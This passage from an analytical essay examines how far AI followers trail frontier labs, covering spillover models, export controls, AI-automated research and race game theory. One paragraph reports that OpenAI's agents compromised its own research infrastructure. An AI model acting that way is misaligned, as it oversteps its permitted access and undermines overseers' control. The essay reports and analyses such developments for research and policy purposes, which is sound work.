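If *u* is close to zero, the factor is close to 1, and a follower six months behind needs about six months to catch up. If *u* is about 3.9, the factor is 2, and the same lag takes 12 months to close. Spillover then contributes 3.9 times as much to the follower's progress as its own research does, or about 80% of the total. The monthly share *δ* is ln(4.9)/12, or about 13%. The earlier example of a follower 12 points behind used these same proportions.

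The 80% figure depends heavily on the lag and catch-up time that Gan assumed. If the catch-up time stays at 12 months, spillover would account for 94% of the follower's progress with a four-month lag and 58% with an eight-month lag.

The formula also assumes that the follower's own research never speeds up. In Gan's full model, research speeds up as compute grows and as AI does more of the work. The table shows the full model's results for followers that start six months behind.

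| Share of initial progress from spillover | Speed of own research, compared with the leader's | Months to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 12.0 |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 |
| None | 71% | 6.0 |
| None (same compute as the leader) | 100% | 4.4 |

The follower in the last row needs less than six months because compute keeps growing, so it has more now than the leader had when making the same progress. A six-month lead is therefore much less secure against a rival with equally good chips and researchers than against one that relies on copying, even though the two rivals' models are equally good today.

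Gan's 80% is hard to reconcile with the Institute for Progress figures. In the simple version of Gan's model, if China lost all spillover, it would slow to a fifth of its present speed and keep falling further behind. On the Institute's figures, losing distillation would leave China about 13 months behind, and the lag would stay the same as long as the ratio of compute did not change. The two agree better on what would happen if the leader halted. If China's own compute puts it 13 months behind, it would reach the leader's present level within about 13 months even without copying, which is close to the AI Futures Project's figure of 12 months.

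### Defences and chip rules in late 2026

American companies made distillation harder in the second half of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, which is especially useful for training, and have become better at detecting accounts that collect data on a large scale. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers are collecting 90–99% less data. OpenAI reports that its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. The Hindustan Times article suggests that these measures might cost Anthropic 5–7% of its revenue.

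A 90% fall in data may reduce spillover by less than 90%, because followers still have the data they collected earlier and can still learn from research, former staff and cheaper training tasks. Anthropic expects some distillers to get around the new measures.

Even a partial reduction in spillover could matter. In the simple version of Gan's model, halving the effectiveness of spillover would eventually double the gap, so a six-month lag would become 12 months. Half of that increase would take about 10 months. Reducing spillover would also give a leader that stopped more time before the follower caught up. In the full model, halving spillover lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5.

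Chip controls mainly affect the follower's own research. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that American export controls had already made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department extended the controls to rented chips. Foreign data centres now need a licence to give Chinese-owned companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Some existing providers must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

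If the rule removed all the rented chips, which supply a third of the compute that China can use for its most advanced models, the American advantage in compute would grow by half. At 3.25 months per doubling, that would add about two months to the lead. ChinaTalk estimates that the rule is worth six months, but it is measuring the lead in compute, which needn't equal the lead in models. It also doubts whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule. The department will decide each application individually and hasn't said what criteria it will use.

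Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, expects limits on distillation to take effect first, by slowing updates to existing models, because developers use distilled data mostly in post-training. Limits on chips should have their main effect later, on the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models.

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the new rules could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the worst case, if Moonshot lost all its overseas compute, the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year. But Lin reports that analysts expect Huawei's chips to replace part of the missing compute by 2027.

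## When a short lag becomes a large one

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that if AI progress became explosive, "it's plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive". He expected AI systems to be doing AI research by then, so a few months might separate a model about as capable as a person from one far more capable. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes this alongside an Anthropic pitch deck, in which the company predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

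Companies have since trained those models, and the best followers are still only about three to seven months behind, so the pitch deck's dates look wrong. The argument behind the dates is harder to dismiss, because AI began to lead a substantial share of AI research only in 2026.

### The feedback loop

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that building a frontier model takes engineering and research. Engineering includes writing code and overseeing training, while research includes deciding what to try. Suppose a company trains a model that can do much of the engineering. The company runs thousands of copies, so its researchers can test more ideas each month. Some ideas work, so the next model is better and arrives sooner. That model can do more of the engineering and some of the research, so the one after it arrives sooner too.

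People call this process recursive self-improvement. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez points out that each round also leaves less time to check that a new model is safe before it helps build the next one.

A follower can take the same steps with weaker models. Amadori and colleagues describe the expectation that once AI does most AI research, any gap between leader and follower can only grow, and faster and faster. The capability gap does grow this way as long as both sides keep accelerating, but the lag in time grows only if the follower takes longer than the leader did to get from one capability level to the next.

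### An example with assumed numbers

Gan's model shows the difference. Its capability scale ends at 1, the point where AI surpasses human scientists in every field. If *F* is the leader's capability and *t* is the time in months, the leader's monthly progress at full speed is

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = 0.0123 \times 10^{F} \times 2^{t/12}$$

The leader starts at 0.0123 a month. The term 10^F is the feedback, which makes research ten times as productive at the top of the scale as at the bottom. The last term comes from growing compute. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months but that it takes four times the compute to double the speed of research, so this term doubles once a year. The solution is

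$$F(t) = -\log_{10}\left[1 - 0.492\left(2^{t/12} - 1\right)\right]$$

which reaches 1 after 18 months. Now add a follower that takes exactly the same path six months later.

| Month | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Capability gap | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6 months |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6 months |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 6 months |

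(The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures.) The capability gap grows sevenfold in a year, even though the lag stays the same. By month 18 the leader's AI is better than any human scientist, and the follower's is less than a third of the way there. The gap widens because the leader's progress speeds up. The leader covers a quarter of the whole scale in its last month, about 19 times as much as in its first.

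This calculation uses assumed parameters, so it isn't evidence about whether AI will develop this way. Gan took the 18 months from an example by the AI Futures Project and chose the strength of the feedback for illustration. The follower also reaches 1, in month 24, six months after the leader. If there is little left to gain beyond that point, the gap closes as abruptly as it opened, and the leader will have been the only one with such models for six months. The calculation doesn't show whether that would be enough for military dominance.

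### When the lag itself grows

The example also assumes that the leader has twice the follower's compute on any given date, because compute doubles every six months and the follower is on the same path six months later. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the real gap is larger. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart by this estimate, and the United States has about nine times as much as China.

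The next table shows the results of Gan's equation for different amounts of compute. Every follower reaches 0 in month 6, six months after the leader, and gets no help from the leader's advances.

| Follower's compute, compared with the leader's | Capability at month 18 | Month it reaches 1 | Lag at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.52 | 20.4 | 2.4 months |
| Half | 0.29 | 24.0 | 6.0 months |
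| 1/3.5 | 0.20 | 27.3 | 9.3 months |
| 1/9 | 0.11 | 33.4 | 15.4 months |

A follower with as much compute as the leader makes up most of its lag, because it has more chips when it reaches each level of capability than the leader had at that level. With a ninth of the leader's compute, a six-month lag grows to more than 15 months. On these assumptions, the feedback widens the gap in capability, but whether the lag in time also grows depends on how much compute the follower has relative to the leader.

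Spillover helps keep a short lag from growing, because the follower can imitate the leader. Running Gan's equations for a full-speed race puts Gan's follower, which relies heavily on imitation, at about 0.36 in month 18, roughly five months behind. Without imitation, the same follower would need about 20 months to reach the leader's starting point. A leader could therefore turn a short lag into a long one by keeping its methods and best models secret. Gan assumes that imitation always closes the same share of the gap, which is probably too generous to the follower late in such a race, since nobody can imitate a model they have no access to.

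### How much AI research AI does

In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research work, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, its agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour in the research organisation. Very little of their output was high-level planning.

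The company published a second report on 18 November under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). In October, agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing software to run finished models.

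The 46% covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over to agents. OpenAI warned that changes in which tasks they chose could explain part of the rise, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Researchers may have learned which tasks suit agents, which would exaggerate the improvement, or they may have started handing over harder work, which would hide some of it.

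The figure also doesn't measure whether the ideas come from people or AI. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, researchers credited people with every central idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. That is a notable change in two months, though the evidence comes from only a few interviews.

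OpenAI's use of agents has grown much more than its rate of progress on its broadest measure of results. Its internal version of Epoch AI's index shows progress of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is about 17% faster. Between May and October, the time agents worked per researcher grew 11-fold. The two indexes and periods don't match exactly, and recent agent work may not have reached finished models yet, but the contrast is a good reason not to treat greater use of agents as progress.

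Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents an index of the share of the company's research and development that its model Claude leads. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, on which Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

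The 26% is the share of the work that Claude leads, not the amount by which research speeds up. If that share took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people still have to supervise it. Anthropic estimated the share from Slack messages and other internal records, using ratings from its own models. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method for this and that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI's work.

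### Is progress speeding up?

The best evidence on this is the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI capabilities and risks, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3 (findings quoted at length by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

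Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the number ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

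Anthropic's staff gave much larger numbers, estimating in informal polls that the company's latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and even an accurate figure would not mean that models improved 12 times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast for overall progress to double. Anthropic's estimate in the spring implied that they would have to work about 40 times as fast.

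Frontier progress has nearly doubled in speed before, and followers kept up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. China's lag peaked at 14 months that May and has been shorter since.

Other companies could reproduce the reasoning method within months. The current acceleration could be harder to copy, because it comes partly from models that only Anthropic's staff can use. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October.

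In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, and he had no doubt that the main cause was AI helping to build AI. Fist and colleagues are more cautious. They think the evidence points to rapid progress towards automating AI research but is less clear on how much this will speed up gains in capabilities. METR's later report strengthens Amodei's case, but it covers only one company and much of its evidence is redacted, so the size of the effect is still very uncertain.

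### What limits the feedback

Agents can propose ideas and write code quickly, but testing an idea takes chips. AI Futures Project modelled near-superintelligent AI increasing the number of top researchers a thousandfold while compute stayed the same. In its model, progress became only 25 times as fast because the researchers had to wait for experiments. In OpenAI's survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's people, or 30% of its compute, to keep their agents for three months, which suggests that they found compute harder to do without than colleagues.

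Extra compute has diminishing returns too, because people and agents can't do some research steps in parallel. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times as much compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to Gan's assumption that four times the input doubles the speed. Redwood's guess about staff and the AI Futures Project's result for researchers are also close to that assumption. All of these are judgements or models, so they may agree only because the people who produced them think alike.

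These bottlenecks weaken the argument for a decisive lead but don't refute it. At 25 times the present speed, a leader would make as much progress in six months as it would in 12 and a half years at today's rate.

A stronger objection is that each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Naam estimates in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?* that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If Naam is right, AI assistance speeds up the leader for a while, but each round adds less than the one before. The follower gets the same assistance later, so the capability gap widens and then narrows.

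Naam also argues that benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares data from inside OpenAI with forecasts based on METR's tests. From June to October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than those forecasts implied. This is useful evidence against the fastest forecasts. It also makes it less clear how much METR's doubling matters in practice, though it doesn't contradict the doubling itself, which concerns well-specified tasks.

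Open-ended research seems to be the weakest area. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a Princeton-based team gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, along with six days, computing resources and thousands of dollars to spend on running models. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed promising directions but abandoned their most ambitious targets on the first day, and they responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of trying something else. Both stopped with more than half of the model budget unspent. The test covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. But choosing a direction and recognising a dead end are central to research, and OpenAI's 46% figure mostly doesn't measure these skills.

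A follower also gets good research agents some months after the leader, and those months can matter a lot while the agents are improving quickly. According to Anthropic's figures, Claude led almost none of the work in February and a quarter of it six months later. Being able to buy the leader's released models shortens a follower's wait, but not for the leader's strongest internal models.

Leaders also lose time. In July OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used for training and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In August it restricted work on Astra again because the model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI kept its chips in use, and in the week after the August restrictions, increased training on other models offset about 85% of the fall in Astra's share.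 Parrack also counts failed training runs, further pauses and a cancelled release, and estimates that OpenAI lost weeks to months in total. That is substantial compared with a six-month lead, and Parrack argues that OpenAI might have lost no time by working at a slower, steadier pace.

### What would settle the question

A lead becomes permanent only if the calendar lag keeps growing, and that lag can grow by at most a month each month. A growing capability gap isn't enough to show that the lead is becoming permanent. If the frontier's speed on Epoch's index doubled from 14 to 28 points a year and followers stayed seven months behind, the gap would grow from about 8 points to about 16, but followers could still be taking the same path later. A lag of well over a year by the end of 2027 would be strong evidence for Aschenbrenner's view, while a lag still around six months would count heavily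 against it.

The leader's speed should also keep rising. An extrapolation of Anthropic's figures, quoted by thezvi, has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. If that happens and Anthropic's models are still improving at only about twice the old rate, compute or diminishing returns must be limiting the feedback. If they are improving at four or five times the old rate, Naam's estimate was probably too low. The comparison should include open-ended work, because a rise confined to easily checked tasks would not settle the dispute.

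Comparing American followers with Chinese ones could help separate the effects of compute and better internal models. In August, Google, xAI and Meta were about as far behind as the best Chinese companies. If American companies with plenty of chips catch up while Chinese ones fall further back, compute is the likelier explanation. If they all fall further back, the leaders' unreleased models are probably responsible. METR's study covers only Anthropic, so it can't show whether followers are accelerating too. A similar study of Google or Meta would be more useful for understanding the lag than another study of the leader.

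## Why it matters who is ahead

Two followers that are equally far behind can still have good reason to act differently. A follower can often gain time by testing its systems less and releasing them sooner, which makes an accident more likely. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how bad it would be if the leader won, which depends on who the leader is.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race to build the first very powerful AI as a game between teams. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that hits every team.

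In the model, a team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, which would need an *e* above 1. A team can hate its rival and still have an *e* below 1. When discussing whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024).

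Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then its chance of a safe win. If the laggard accepts defeat, its expected value is (1 − *e*)*s*. Cutting corners pays when

$$s - \Delta > (1 - e)s, \quad \text{which means} \quad es > \Delta$$

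To stop the laggard from trying, the leader has to lower its safety to Δ/*e* if its lead, Δ, is smaller than the enmity, *e*. If its lead is at least as large as *e*, it can take every precaution. With a lead of 0.3, the leader can be fully safe if enmity is 0.3 or less, but its safety falls to 0.5 if enmity is 0.6 and to 0.3 if enmity is 1. The leader wins in all three cases, but its victory is much more dangerous when enmity is high.

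The formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster when *μ* is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The percentages illustrate the model and aren't forecasts. Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column. Extra teams increase the risk here, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. At *μ* = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

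Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that learns it is weak has more reason to take risks, and so does one that learns its rival is just ahead. When teams know their own capabilities (private information), whether also knowing their rivals' (full information) makes the race safer depends on enmity and on how much capability matters. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, full information is safer than private information in the table. With an enmity of 1 and *μ* = 2, private information is safer, with a risk of 33% compared with 42% under full information.

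### When haste pays

A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows the laggard's choice. If the laggard is careful, it has a 20% chance of winning, and a 5% risk of causing a disaster if it wins. If it rushes, it has a 50% chance of winning, but the risk if it wins is 30%. If the leader wins, the risk is 5%.

| Outcome | Careful laggard | Hasty laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Laggard wins safely | 19% | 35% |
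| Leader wins safely | 76% | 47.5% |
| Disaster | 5% | 17.5% |

The expected value of being careful is 0.19 + 0.76(1 − *e*), and the expected value of haste is 0.35 + 0.475(1 − *e*), so haste is better only if *e* is above about 0.44. Haste makes a disaster 12.5 percentage points more likely and a safe win for the leader 28.5 points less likely, and the threshold is the ratio of these changes, 12.5 ÷ 28.5. A laggard should therefore hurry only if it thinks the leader's victory is at least 44% as bad as a disaster, on a scale where its own safe win counts as zero.

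The level of enmity above which a laggard does better by being hasty depends on the leader's behaviour. If the leader's system were safe only 85% of the time, that threshold would be 0.37. A laggard with an enmity of 0.4 would then switch from care to haste, even though its opinion of the leader had not changed. A race to the bottom can start this way between rivals who would both rather be careful.

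Enmity also depends on how bad a disaster would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) separates the winner's advantage over the loser, *W*, from the harm of losing control of a superintelligent AI, *C*, and sets the value of a safe win at 1. In Armstrong's terms, enmity is *W*/(1 + *C*). Even if the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), the laggard in the example should be careful once *C* is above about 1.3. A government that regards defeat as a catastrophe can therefore still have good reason not to rush, if it thinks losing control would be considerably worse.

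Their model also includes a case where the leader pauses, because it fears a disaster and would probably win anyway, while the laggard keeps racing because the pause gives it a small chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible as fear of disaster grows. Their evidence about fear comes mostly from open letters and opinion polls, which are a weak guide to how governments would choose. Two of them also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

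### Races between states

In Armstrong's model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp[-m(k_1 - k_2)]}$$

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state ahead by 0.2 wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6 and 98% if *m* is 20.

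More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small gain from cutting corners is more likely to change the result. Armstrong's warning that information can increase the danger also depends on decisiveness. In the main illustration, with an enmity of 0.9, knowing each other's capabilities makes the race more dangerous only when decisiveness (*m*) is above about 6. Below that, openness helps, because a state that can see it is far behind has little reason to take risks. Believing that a lead of months will decide everything can therefore make a race more dangerous, even if the belief is false.

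Emery-Xu and colleagues give two reasons why enmity might be high. The first is that the states may already be rivals. To build an atomic bomb before Germany, the United States took risks that it presumably would not have taken to beat Britain. The second is that the technology may shift power so much that losing is dangerous. Even bitter rivals have little reason to cut corners on a new fighter jet, because coming second does them little harm.

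Democracies may be more averse to disasters than autocracies, as their greater care over military casualties suggests. If so, a democracy will take fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because it expects the autocracy to be less careful. The risk of disaster also rises if the losing state's tests can cause one as well as the winner's, because each state then bears the full burden of its own caution but controls only part of the danger.

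How far behind a laggard is matters as well as how hostile it is. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that a laggard holds back if it has little chance of winning or is only moderately hostile. A very hostile laggard that is close enough to win will deploy a technology before it understands the risks. In that case the danger falls if the laggard catches up, because it also learns to use the technology more safely. In Armstrong's result, by contrast, a closer race is always more dangerous. A developer six months behind looks more like the laggard that could win than the one with little chance, so its hostility probably matters a lot.

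### What people do when they fall behind

There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants race in pairs. In each round, a Safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an Unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also gave a larger immediate payoff, but raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

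The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players were no more careful with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The clearest pattern the researchers found afterwards was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, with odds about 1.8 times as high in the fullest analysis.

The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is much weaker. The effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and it ran in the opposite direction for players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves. The experiment also doesn't test enmity, because setbacks hit only the player who took the risk and nobody had a reason to fear one opponent more than another. It supports the idea that one player's haste makes others hasty, but provides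 little evidence on whether people become more reckless against a rival they fear.

### How rivals differ

In Armstrong's model, every team has the same enmity towards every other team. Actual rivals differ in at least four ways that affect how much a team loses by falling behind and what it can do about it.

It matters who is ahead partly because rivals might use a lead differently. A company might use it to take customers, while a foreign government might use it for coercion. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) shows how much the case for racing depends on what the winner would do. Supporters of racing assume that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage (enough power to dominate every rival) and that an authoritarian winner would use it to dominate them permanently. If the losers could catch up later, losing would be much less bad. There is therefore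 less reason for hostility towards a rival whose lead is likely to be short.

Rivals who would all prefer to slow down can do so safely if a common authority can punish cheating. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that three racing companies would cross its capability scale in 18 months, and estimates that the rule best for all three together would stretch this to 69 months. That estimate depends on a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. One company slowing down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

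A government can enforce a safety agreement among companies in its own country, but it has to use its power. The safety accord that six American companies signed at the White House in September 2026 has no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. Governments have no such authority above them, so a bargain between them must give each side its own reason to comply. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a particular technology. In Gan's model of rival countries, a mutual pause holds only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either side gains from the pause.

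It matters whether anyone can identify and stop whoever is ahead, because threats and inspections work only against a known rival. South Africa developed nuclear weapons in secret, assembled its first in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. The United States suspected a weapons programme and cut off nuclear fuel exports, but Emery-Xu and colleagues say the international response was moderate because other countries didn't know how far South Africa had got. The problem is worse with an open-weight model, since thousands of unknown users may have copies.

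**A rival's progress does less harm if the laggard can learn from it.** Gan models the extreme case in which every company publishes its findings immediately. No company can then get ahead, and each one's research advances everyone's AI, so each bears all the extra danger that its speed creates. In the model, the companies slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. Real publication is delayed and incomplete, and foreign rivals can read it too. But the result suggests that a leader who shares its work is less threatening than an equally advanced one who keeps everything secret.

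### Objections to the race model

Critics of race models object that the conclusions follow from payoffs that nobody has measured. Two papers that both argue against racing show how much the choice matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the view they oppose as a prisoner's dilemma, while Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma. The numbers show what one state gets in each case:

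| Game | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Trust dilemma | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. In the trust dilemma, it should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Game theory can't show which set of payoffs is right, because that depends on how dangerous the technology is and what the winner would do.

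Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing looks rational. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligent AI carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it. If the United States regards a Chinese victory as just as bad as losing control (an enmity of 1), it should go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. But suppose that China would also run a 10% risk of losing control, and that the United States would be as happy if nobody built the system as if it built one safely. Going ahead then makes sense only if enmity is above 0.44, coincidentally the same threshold as in the earlier example.

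Another objection is that governments and companies are made up of people who disagree. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that military planners, intelligence analysts, scientists and political leaders in one government can judge the same uncertainties differently. They may also disagree about what counts as winning. Katzke and Futerman warn that the few people in control of a superintelligent American AI would also gain enormous power over other Americans, so many citizens could lose even if their country won. Enmity is still a useful concept because it can describe the views of whoever makes the decision, but those views may differ from the public's and could change suddenly under new leaders.

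A laggard may also misjudge its rival. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that when the Americans discovered their mistake in 1961, they had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The United States kept building and had more than 1,000 by 1965, so the false alarm can't explain the whole build-up. Albert Einstein later said that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known that the German atomic programme would fail.

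AI capabilities may be even easier to misjudge than missiles, because nobody can count them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and that American efforts to win could provoke it to do so. A mistake about a rival's intentions can do harm even if the rival never responds. In the earlier example, a laggard whose true enmity is 0.2 should be careful. If it wrongly believes its enmity should be 0.6, it will choose haste and raise the risk of disaster from 5% to 17.5%.

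## Falling behind a company in the same country

An AI company that falls six months behind a competitor in its own country soon has to charge less. Processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance cost $17 at the end of 2024 and 50 cents in November 2026, according to figures from the research firm Morningstar quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. If the price fell steadily, it fell by about 60% every six months. At that rate, a company whose best model only matches the leader's from six months ago can expect to charge about 40% of the leader's original price.

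Lower prices and fewer customers leave the company less money for the chips and researchers it needs to catch up, so it could fall further behind. But Google, Meta and OpenAI have each fallen behind at some point since 2022, and all three are still competing.

### How a weaker model costs money

Buyers strongly prefer new models. In Anthropic's latest reported quarter, more than 80% of revenue came from models less than six months old. A company six months behind wouldn't necessarily lose 80% of its revenue, because customers tend to move to their supplier's newest model whether or not they need it. But old models bring in little once better ones are on sale. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) found a similar pattern in payments by customers of Ramp, an American company that handles business spending. The top models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 69.5% of those customers'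 AI spending in October.

Most of the money also comes from very few customers. In Kharazian's sample of 70,000 businesses, about 700, or 1%, provide 80% of the revenue. The median business in that top group spends $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with $16 for the median business overall. A developer can therefore lose most of its revenue while keeping nearly all its customers.

Analysts disagree about how easily these customers switch. Kharazian, quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*, says AI now moves so fast that it "overrides the typical forces of vendor stickiness". PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) gives a lead on benchmarks a half-life of six to 12 months but argues that switching costs last, because companies build a coding tool deep into their software and compliance systems. Both could be right, since a better product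 can win new spending within months even if few customers cancel their old contracts.

Investors respond quickly too. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, then $65 billion in late May at $965 billion, according to Saini and Wang in *Anthropic moves toward IPO, stepping up race with OpenAI*. Anthropic sold 6.7% of the company in the May round. Raising the same amount at February's valuation would have required selling about 17%.

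A bad quarter has the opposite effect. In mid-August shareholders were talking about a $2 trillion valuation for Anthropic's planned stock-market listing. Quarterly revenue growth then slowed from 145% to 45%, and expectations fell to about $1.3 trillion. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker in practice than OpenAI's new Astra. If so, a few months of weaker models helped cut the company's expected value by about a third, though investors were also growing nervous about AI companies in general.

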